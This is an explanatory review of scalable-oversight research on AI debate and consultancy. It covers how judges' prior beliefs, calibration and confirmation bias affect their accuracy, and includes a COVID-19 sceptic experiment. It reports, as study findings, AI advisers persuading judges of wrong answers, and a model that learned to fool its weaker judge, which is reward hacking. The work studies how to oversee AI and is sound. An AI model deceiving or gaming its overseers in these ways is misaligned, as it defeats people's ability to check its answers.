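# How Judges' Prior Beliefs Affect Accuracy in AI Debate and Consultancy Experiments

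## Debate, consultancy and what a prior belief should do to a verdict

Debate and consultancy are two protocols from scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer is correct. In a consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters picked at random, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers count how often the judge is right. Some use a weaker language model as a cheap substitute for the human judge.

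Judges often have a belief about the specific question before hearing any argument. This belief, together with how sure the judge is of it, is the judge's prior. For example, someone asked whether a homemade cloth mask filters less than a surgical one has probably thought about it already, and may be wrong. A strong prior might lead a judge to reject a correct argument, or to accept a wrong one more easily. It might also help, since many strong beliefs are true. Distinguishing a prior's harmful influence from reasonable reliance on it requires a standard for how much an argument should change the judge's belief, and probability theory provides one.

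### Why people would judge arguments

Developers train language models partly on human feedback, by having people rate outputs and pushing the model towards those rated highly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain when this method becomes unreliable. On simple tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. On still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer can be too subtle for the person to spot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings will produce models that merely sound truthful.

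Irving and his co-authors proposed having a second, equally capable system look for the flaw. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and each agent aims only to win. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

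A mathematical example shows how debate could help a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, debate lets a judge capable only of quick checks settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems such a judge could settle by checking a single written answer.

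Irving and his co-authors offered the proof as an analogy. With human judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Their experiment did not test this on people. Two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. The proof also assumes that the judge gets the last check right, and a prior belief can make the judge get it wrong. Alice may open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, while Bob's reply depends on premises that both agents accept and the judge does not. Irving and his co-authors raised this concern, citing research on belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. Seven years later, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial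 Claims* that no systematic study had yet examined whether debate guides people with differing priors towards the truth.

### How the two protocols run

Michael and colleagues ran the version that most later experiments are based on. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states a probability for each before any arguments. Two debaters, one assigned to each answer, write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. Then the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation from a source text. The software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them. On each turn, the judge may ask questions and revises the probabilities. The judge also chooses when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round.

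Their consultancy setup is the same except that there is no opponent. The consultant gets twice the character allowance, so a round of consultancy has as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. The consultant is randomly assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one expert of unknown honesty faces one person who cannot check the expert's claims. Because the assignment is random, the consultant's defense of an answer is not in itself evidence for that answer, and a judge who knows the rules can learn only from what the consultant says.

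Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) changed some details of the earlier design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They fixed the length at three rounds, had the debaters write simultaneously in every round, and ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. Judges who could question the debaters had identical accuracy to judges who only read a finished debate. But these judges had no reason to hold a prior view. Judges who do hold one might gain more from being able to ask about the exact point their belief depends on.

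In open consultancy, by contrast, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself, and a capable adviser usually chooses well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in every role. Its adviser picked the correct answer on 84% of text questions where judge and adviser had the same information. On questions like those, the odds that the adviser's choice is correct are about 5 to 1, before considering its arguments. But the judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen rightly or wrongly. In open debate, where a second model had to oppose the first one's choice, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, though they did somewhat worse on the right ones.

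Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In everyday use the model has normally chosen its own answer, so open consultancy is the closer match. Debate also looks better when compared with assigned consultancy, because Kenton's team acknowledged that a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

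### How the early experiments kept priors out

From 2022 to 2024, experimenters mostly avoided the problem of priors by asking questions on which judges could have no prior opinion. Many of these came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset based on long texts, chiefly science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with the passage; a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Arguments did not raise accuracy in either. Michael's team hid the story completely. Their judges' initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and they reached 84% accuracy when skilled people debated, against 74% in consultancy. According to *Training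 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael's team attributed the contrast with the earlier failures to longer debates, judges who could not read the story at all, and the freedom to ask questions. Khan's team also hid the story but used AI debaters, and human judges scored 60% from the question alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Kenton's team added mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, and on these debate gave model judges little or no advantage over answering unaided. Results in 2026 are still mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairs of models, the three in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. Kenton,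 Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the effect of debate on training. A model rewarded by a weaker judge soon learned to fool that judge when it argued alone, but the judge stayed reliable when the model faced an opponent whose critiques had a word limit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied priors directly, with 507 human participants.

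Hiding the story from judges gives each of them a prior near 50%, which makes for a clean test of whether arguments carry information but doesn't show what happens when a judge starts at 90%. Michael and colleagues listed as a limitation that they had not tested debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias. The other safeguard used at the time was a baseline in which judges answer with no help. This measures how much a group of judges already knows, but not which judges changed their minds or in which direction. Measuring that requires each judge to answer both before and after the arguments, as in the experiments of Rahman's and Carro's teams. Without the first answer, a final accuracy of 70% could come from good arguments or from judges who already knew the answer.

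Both of those teams also recorded the judge's general outlook, such as a mainstream or a sceptical view of COVID-19 science. This is broader than a prior and best treated separately, because a judge whose general outlook is accurate can still be wrong about a particular claim. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a person who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 and who may, because of that belief, misjudge the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

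### What an unbiased judge would do

The standard for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other, so a judge who gives the right answer a 40% chance holds odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, in its favour. The arguments enter as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of hearing these arguments if the answer is correct, divided by the probability of hearing them if it is not. The rule is then

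posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Take a debate whose arguments favour the truth 4 to 1, and let judges with different priors read it.

| Belief in the right answer before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief in the right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Two judges can read the same transcript, give it the same weight and still reach different verdicts. One starts 60% sure of the wrong answer, ends 73% sure of the right one and changes the verdict. The other starts 90% sure of the wrong answer, ends only 31% sure of the right one and still gets the question wrong. Their final answers alone would make the first judge seem open-minded and the second stubborn.

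The second judge's belief rose from 10% to 31%, but a record of right and wrong answers does not show this change. Changing that judge's verdict would take arguments with a combined strength of more than 9 to 1. A further argument worth 4 to 1 would be enough if it were independent of the first, raising the odds to 16 to 9 and the belief to 64%. Repeating the first argument would add nothing, which matters in practice with AI debaters. When Michael's team had GPT-4 debate, 35% of the material it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

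The same rule protects judges who start out right. Suppose the dishonest side argues better and the transcript favours the falsehood 4 to 1. A judge 60% sure of the truth drops to 27% and switches to the wrong answer. A judge 90% sure drops only to 69% and stays correct. Whether firmness helps therefore depends on how often firm beliefs are true. If people who say they are 90% sure are right nine times in ten, their resistance helps them in nine cases and hurts them in one. If they are right only half the time, they will resist far too much because they started out too confident, even if they weighed the arguments well.

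So a judge's refusal to change their mind doesn't prove bias. Better evidence comes from using the rule in reverse, to infer from a judge's change in belief how much weight they gave the arguments. Suppose judges with no opinion read a transcript and move from 50% to 80%, which means they treated the arguments as carrying a ratio of 4 to 1. If a judge who starts at 10% reads the same transcript and finishes at 12%, that judge treated the arguments as worth only about 1.2 to 1. This might still be a general slowness to change, if the judge discounts every argument in the same proportion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or overweight information that fits what one already believes. A judge with this bias would give full weight to arguments for their own side and only a fraction of it to equally strong arguments for the other.

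An important complication is that the likelihood ratio depends partly on the reader. Someone who believes that medical journals suppress inconvenient findings has a reason to discount a quotation from one, so neutral readers' responses are a poor standard for judging how that person responds. If the person is mistaken, the mistake is in a background belief about sources, and a debater will not correct it by quoting more journals, however sound the quotations are.

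### Counting the judges who change sides

Experiments on debate usually report judges' answers, so much of the evidence consists of counts of judges who switched. A helpful switch is a change from the wrong answer to the right one, and a harmful switch is the reverse. Only a judge who starts out right can make a harmful switch, so the harmful rate *h* is the share of initially right judgments that end up wrong. Likewise, the helpful rate *b* is the share of initially wrong judgments that end up right.

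Published figures sometimes use all sessions as the denominator instead, and readers can easily confuse the two. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, Rahman's team recorded harmful switches in 8.6% of debate sessions. Judges had started with the right answer in 64.2% of those sessions, so the harmful rate per opportunity was 8.6 divided by 64.2, or about 13%.

The two rates and the starting accuracy *a* determine where a group finishes. Of the judgments that start right, a share 1 − *h* stay right, which contributes *a*(1 − *h*). Of the 1 − *a* that start wrong, a share *b* come over, which contributes (1 − *a*)*b*. Adding the two gives

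final accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

Subtracting the starting accuracy *a* gives the gain, *b* − *a*(*b* + *h*), which shrinks steadily as *a* rises. Suppose three groups of 100 judges respond to arguments in the same way, with a harmful rate of 10% and a helpful rate of 40%.

| Right at the start | Harmful switches | Helpful switches | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 24 | 60 | +20 |
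| 70 | 7 | 12 | 75 | +5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4 | 85 | −5 |

The group that knew least gains four times as much accuracy as the middle group, and the best-informed group becomes less accurate, even though everyone in the table is equally open to argument. With these rates, a group breaks even at a starting accuracy of 80%, or *b* / (*b* + *h*). A group with a mistaken belief will nearly always start with low accuracy, so a large improvement does not show that its members were unusually willing to learn.

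The same caution applies when comparing experiments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in Carro's experiment and from 63.2% to 70.1% in Rahman's. Carro and colleagues note that their judges gained more but also started lower. With a harmful rate of 9% and a helpful rate of 34% for both groups, the formula gives finishing accuracies of 57.5% and 70.0%, almost exactly the published ones. The judges in the two experiments may well have responded differently to arguments, but the accuracy gains alone cannot establish this.

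Guessing also produces switches. A judge who picks at random both before and after the debate will, if wrong at first, switch to the right answer half the time. A group of such judges that happened to start at 40% accuracy would rise to 50% by guessing alone. A helpful rate of 50% therefore suggests that the debate helped if the harmful rate is 10%, but not if the harmful rate is also 50%, which is what guessing would produce. The best check would be a control group that answers twice with nothing in between.

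The rates also don't measure fairness by themselves. Under the odds rule, unbiased judges who start 90% sure of a wrong answer should make fewer helpful switches than unbiased judges who start 60% sure and read the same transcripts. A sceptical group may therefore have a low helpful rate only because its judges were surer to begin with. A fair comparison between groups requires judges with similar starting confidence. Even then, each rate is an average over individuals who, like Michael's judges, differ in skill.

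### Calibration and the Brier score

All of this depends on judges' calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right four times in five. Michael's team sorted final judgments into bands ten percentage points wide and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with human consultants. In every setting, judges who claimed 90% confidence or more were right less often than they claimed. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their human judges were underconfident in debate. When they discarded debate judgments below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

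A judge who answers 50% to every two-way question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is right. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. It is the average squared difference between the probability the judge gave each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Being 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while saying 50% scores 0.25 either way. A judge who is always 90% sure averages 0.09 when right nine times in ten, and 0.33 when right six times in ten.

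Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. If they computed it in the usual way, judges did slightly better after debate than if they had given every answer a 50% chance, which scores 0.25, and worse than that after consultancy. The consultancy score is about what a judge would get by always being 90% sure and being right 60% of the time, and accuracy after consultancy was in fact 60.0%.

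The way experimenters ask judges for their confidence determines how the answers can be used. Michael's team asked for probabilities and scored each judge by the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a penalty for extra rounds. Under this rule, judges could expect the best score by reporting their true beliefs. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the outset would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with human consultants. Rahman's and Carro's teams asked instead for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and for Carro's participants 0 meant "not at all confident". On a two-way question, the probability of the chosen answer cannot sensibly fall below 50%, since the other answer would then be the better pick. A confidence rating of 30 therefore expresses doubt and cannot be used as a probability in the odds formula.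 Such ratings still allow comparisons between more and less confident judges within one experiment, but they are too imprecise to show that a particular judge changed their belief less than the evidence required.

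## How prior beliefs change the way people rate arguments

Psychologists have studied for decades how people assess arguments about questions they already have views on. Most of this work concerns politics and involves no AI. It shows fairly consistently that people rate an argument more highly when they agree with its conclusion. It is much less clear that giving an argument a low rating keeps people from changing their minds, and few of the experiments can show whether those who did change their minds were right to do so.

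### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, described an experiment that much of the later research responds to. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain a preference for one result.

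The students first read a card with a study's result and reported any change in their views. They then read about the study's method, along with criticisms of it, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had done the work and how convincing the study was. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

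| Who rated which study | 1979 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, study finding deterrence | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Supporters, study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, study finding deterrence | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Opponents, study finding no deterrence | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In both experiments, each group favoured the study that agreed with it, by between 2 and 4 points. Lord and his co-authors called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept supporting evidence at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. After reading about both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become more hostile, by 1.7. Reading the same mixed evidence had apparently moved the two groups further apart, an effect known as attitude polarisation.

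Opponents at first reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty, when they had seen only the result of the study that found deterrence. After reading the method and the criticisms, they reported moving 0.9 points away from it. Debaters supply criticisms of this kind in every round, so a judge who wants a reason to dismiss one side can usually find it in the other side's speeches. The replication casts some doubt on this reversal, because opponents in that study reported moving slightly away from the death penalty as soon as they saw the result.

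Later researchers confirmed biased assimilation more readily than polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, and polarisation when people reported how their own attitudes to capital punishment had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted only moves from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarisation, not moves from neutral to moderate. They concluded that such polarisation does occur, but infrequently.

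Asking people how much their views have changed is a poor way to measure the change, because someone who dislikes the death penalty may use the question to say so again. Researchers can instead ask for people's attitudes before and after they read the evidence and calculate the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this has found polarisation. They also point out that the original experiment had no control condition to show the effect of the evidence, since every student read one study on each side.

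Guess and Coppock gave almost 700 people studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and randomly varied how many studies on each side they read. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each study in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Support for the death penalty itself changed less. The studies against deterrence lowered it by about 0.3 points among conservatives, and the studies in favour left it almost unchanged among liberals.

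Supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence, even though both groups rated the study that opposed their view as less convincing. These findings are compatible, because even evidence that a reader considers weak should shift the reader's view a little. A speech may likewise shift the view of a debate judge who gives it low marks, and an experimenter who collected only the marks would miss this.

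### Belief compared with quality

The death penalty experiment did not vary the quality of the evidence, so it could not show whether belief affects ratings more than quality does. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, designed a task that could. As Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, participants first rate eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rate the quality of one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Good arguments give relevant evidence, while bad ones are circular or appeal to the agreement of an authority or most of the public.

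*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises three experiments with this task that Deans-Browne and Singmann published in the journal *Cognition*. Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but the gap between their ratings of arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating any beliefs, and the results were the same, so reminding people of their opinions did not cause the effect.

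The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For example, one argument for legal abortion began with the harm to women who cannot get an abortion, then objected that abortion treats human lives as disposable, and returned to women's bodily autonomy. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning. Because the evidence was almost identical, the difference in ratings came mainly from whether people liked the conclusion.

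Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) give more exact figures from 112 Americans in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. Participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.96). Each additional point of belief in the conclusion raised the rating by 0.20 points (0.15 to 0.25), or 1.2 points from one end of the belief scale to the other. Belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so people showed no sign of being worse at telling them apart when they disagreed with the conclusion.

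These estimates roughly predict how a judge would compare a good argument with a self-contradictory one for the side the judge favours. The better argument gains 0.68 points for quality. A judge at the very end of the belief scale, who thinks one claim extremely true and its opposite extremely false, gives the favoured side a bonus of 1.2 points, so the worse argument gets the higher rating. If the judge is only one point from the middle, the bonus is 0.4 points and the better argument does. Belief starts to outweigh quality at about 1.7 points from the middle. Debate judges might do better, because they read the two sides together and see each one answered, while these participants saw a single argument per topic.

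The claim that belief matters more than quality also depends on which arguments the experimenters wrote. The 1.2-point effect of belief covers the whole range of possible belief, but the 0.68-point effect of quality compares only two kinds of argument, both made of sensible sentences. Including complete nonsense would have increased the quality effect. Across the experiments, the ratio between the two effects ranges from under two to about three, so the direction of the belief effect is better established than its relative size. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found an effect in the same direction when 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration.

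It is less certain why belief has this effect. Deans-Browne and Roth's team tested one explanation, that an agreeable argument reminds readers of other supporting facts and they give the argument credit for them. If so, people should more often misremember such facts as part of what they read, but a surprise memory test did not show this consistently. The team also notes that the effect need not be irrational. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to expect a mistake in an argument against it. However, a debate judge who marks an argument down because its conclusion seems unlikely, and then weighs the marked-down argument against the original belief, risks counting that belief twice.

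Votes on a public debating website give similar evidence with less experimental control. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 reader votes from debate.org. Many users had listed their political and religious views on their profiles. For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, Durmus and Cardie tried to predict which debater each reader would award more points. Always guessing the more common winning side was right 50.9% of the time. A model that used features of the debaters' language, such as rhetorical questions and politeness, was right 59.6% of the time. A model that used only which debater shared the reader's political ideology reached 80.4%, and adding the language features raised this to just 81.8%.

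For debates about religion, the researchers looked only at readers who had changed their stance, and predicted which debater had convinced them. Shared religious ideology predicted this with 65.4% accuracy and language features did equally well, compared with 56.1% for guessing the more common side. So shared belief was no better than language at predicting who changed a reader's mind, although it was far better at predicting who received points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the topics and ideologies also differed.

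Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language in persuasion. But the language features they used, such as length, pronouns and emotional tone, are poor measures of argument quality. Readers could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have supported a debater because they shared that person's views rather than because they agreed with the argument. AI debaters have no such profile, although a judge might still guess at their politics.

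### Rating, reading and changing one's mind

A judge with a strong belief might rate the opposing argument as weak, spend less time reading it, or keep the same answer regardless of its content. Researchers often treat all of these as confirmation bias, but one can occur without the others. In the death penalty experiments, people gave opposing evidence low ratings but still moved towards it. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the reverse, in that people read opposing arguments attentively but hardly moved.

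Their 40 participants, aged 18 to 34, explored eight topics at a university laboratory while a device tracked their eyes. The topics included universal basic income and whether schools should ban TikTok. For half the topics, participants used a search tool that listed arguments for and against side by side. For the other half, they read a debate among several characters whose lines GPT-4 wrote. Participants could choose and edit the characters. The researchers then calculated what share of reading time went to text that opposed the participant's initial view.

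Participants spent slightly more time on opposing text than on text they agreed with. The opposing share averaged 54% with the search tool and 52% with the debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the median change in belief was zero with both systems, and the average change was small. Participants who spent more of their time on opposing text changed their beliefs somewhat more, but this relationship was not statistically significant and, if anything, was weaker in the debate.

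The reading shares understate how much people avoided the other side. Participants selected about one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by dividing reading time by the number of personas, so the 52% figure describes how long people read each persona, not how much opposing text they read in total. They also excluded sessions in which someone read only one side. People who selected more opposing personas changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38, but this may be because open-minded people do both.

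The usual debate protocol largely prevents this kind of avoidance because the experimenter assigns the debaters and gives them equal space. Avoidance is still possible in designs such as that of Michael's team, where judges decide whom to question and when to stop. A judge with a firm belief could stop as soon as the preferred side has made its case.

Keeping one's answer is the hardest of the three to interpret. Shi's participants may have kept their answers because they were closed to argument, or because GPT-4's short arguments about abortion and corporate tax contained nothing new to them. Ratings of argument quality would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not ask for them.

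Even without human judges, the side with the better-rated arguments does not always win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), language models debated moral and other subjective questions before a model judge. Debaters won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher quality ratings to arguments that went against the debater's own position. Because the judge and the rater were different models, differences between them may explain part of this gap.

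### Convinced people who do change their minds

People talking with a chatbot often change their minds about things they felt sure of. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that these conversations can make people doubt conspiracy theories they believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this effect, along with research in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories.

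Hackenburg's team compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to a recent AI model and others to a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control group, AI moved people about 14 points towards its side. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours researching them, moved people about 8 points.

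Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. This is evidence that arguments can persuade people who disagree. However, the 48% includes people who were only mildly opposed and needed only a small shift to cross the midpoint. It also reflects their views only minutes after the conversation. In a follow-up five to ten months later, an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

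AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were wrong.

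In a debate, both sides have the same amount of space, so neither can win through volume alone, and each has a reason to point out the other's false claims. A consultant has no opponent to point out its false claims. If a judge cannot tell which claims are false, adding more claims will make the consultant more convincing, whichever answer it is defending.

People also seem to resist arguments less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some participants believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back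 less and changed their opinions more.

Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people described AI as having no real opinions, or only fixed ones programmed in by its makers, and saw little point in arguing with it. But people usually test a claim they dislike by arguing back, and examining opposing evidence critically is half of what Lord et al. meant by biased assimilation. Judges who believe they are facing an AI may therefore be less biased against an unwelcome argument but also less likely to catch its errors. Debate partly compensates for this because the opposing debater argues back. However, few people care deeply about when others exercise, and people might argue harder with an AI that challenged a belief important to them.

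### Why a changed opinion may not be a better one

None of these persuasion results measures accuracy. Hackenburg's participants discussed policy proposals, which have no agreed right answer, and Shi's topics were mostly questions about what the law should allow. The death penalty studies that participants read were fictitious. Deans-Browne and Singmann varied the quality of arguments, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion. One of their claims was that human activity is the main cause of climate change. A participant could overrate a circular argument for that claim and still be right about the climate.

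A persuasive consultant can make judges less accurate on average. Suppose that 70% of judges start with the right answer to a factual question, and that a consultant converts 48% of those who disagree with it, whichever answer it defends. (The 48% is borrowed from Hackenburg's political conversations only for illustration.) Accuracy rises to 84% when the consultant argues for the right answer and falls to 36% when it argues for the wrong one. The fall is larger because more judges start out right than wrong. If the consultant defends each answer half the time, accuracy averages 60%, which is 10 points lower than before the judges heard it. A consultant half as persuasive would lower average accuracy by half as much.

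For this group to end up no worse off, the consultant would have to convert people to the truth at least 7/3 times as readily as to the falsehood. Only experiments on questions with known answers can show whether true arguments have an advantage that large.

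## Judges with a firm outlook on a contested topic: the COVID-19 and climate experiment

Rahman and colleagues measured how readily judges with firm views on a subject accept true and false arguments about it, using questions with known answers. In their main experiment, American adults decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, first unaided and then after hearing AI systems argue. Half accepted mainstream COVID-19 science and half were sceptical of it. Both groups became more accurate after debates, by almost the same amount. After consultancies, the sceptics became slightly more accurate and the mainstream judges became less accurate.

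### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They filtered candidates by whether they described themselves as for or against COVID-19 vaccines, then surveyed 650 people about where the virus came from, whether the vaccines are safe and effective, and whether masks protect people. They classed people as sceptics if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks are ineffective. They shortlisted 158 people whose answers were clear and consistent, and ended up with 68 who had also answered thoroughly and without rushing, 34 of each outlook.

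This gave Rahman and colleagues two clearly separated groups but left out people with mixed views, such as those who trust vaccines but doubt masks. It also favoured careful people. The researchers acknowledge that their judges do not represent the US population.

The claims had to meet six criteria, including that the wrong answer was believable to a non-expert, that reliable sources could settle the matter, and that people's existing beliefs about COVID-19 could sway their first answer. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. Another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much of the virus as those with symptoms. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, matched the claims to the survey questions. Each judge received up to 15 claims, with a balance of true and false ones.

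GPT-4o also played every consultant and debater. For each claim, the researchers searched the web for pages supporting the true version and pages supporting the false one, so that advocates for either side had something to cite. Pages supporting the truth were easy to find, but finding the others often required targeted searches of unreliable sites. Because search results show only short extracts, the researchers had GPT-4o expand them into longer passages. Judges could not open the sources and relied on what the advocates told them. The advocates did not know the judge's outlook.

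At the start of a session, the judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed. In a consultancy, the judge wrote at least 50 characters of feedback in every round and the consultant responded to it. In a debate, the two advocates gave opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments. After the third round, the judge answered and rated their confidence again, and explained the decision. A session took about 11 minutes.

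The 68 judges completed 448 usable consultancies, 227 by mainstream judges and 221 by sceptics. Afterwards, 51 of them judged 448 debates, 232 by mainstream judges and 216 by sceptics.

### Accuracy by outlook

| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
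| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues say that debate's improvement was greatest for mainstream judges, at up to 15.2 points, and that debate also helped sceptics, by 4.7 points. These figures are the differences between each group's final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, not the amount by which debate itself raised accuracy, which was about 7 points in both groups.

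Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Almost half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points, so they would have done better to keep their first answers. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and the remaining 0.8 was a difference in starting accuracy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, but 2.7 of those arose because they happened to start more accurate in the debate sessions. Debate improved their accuracy by only 2 points more than consultancy did.

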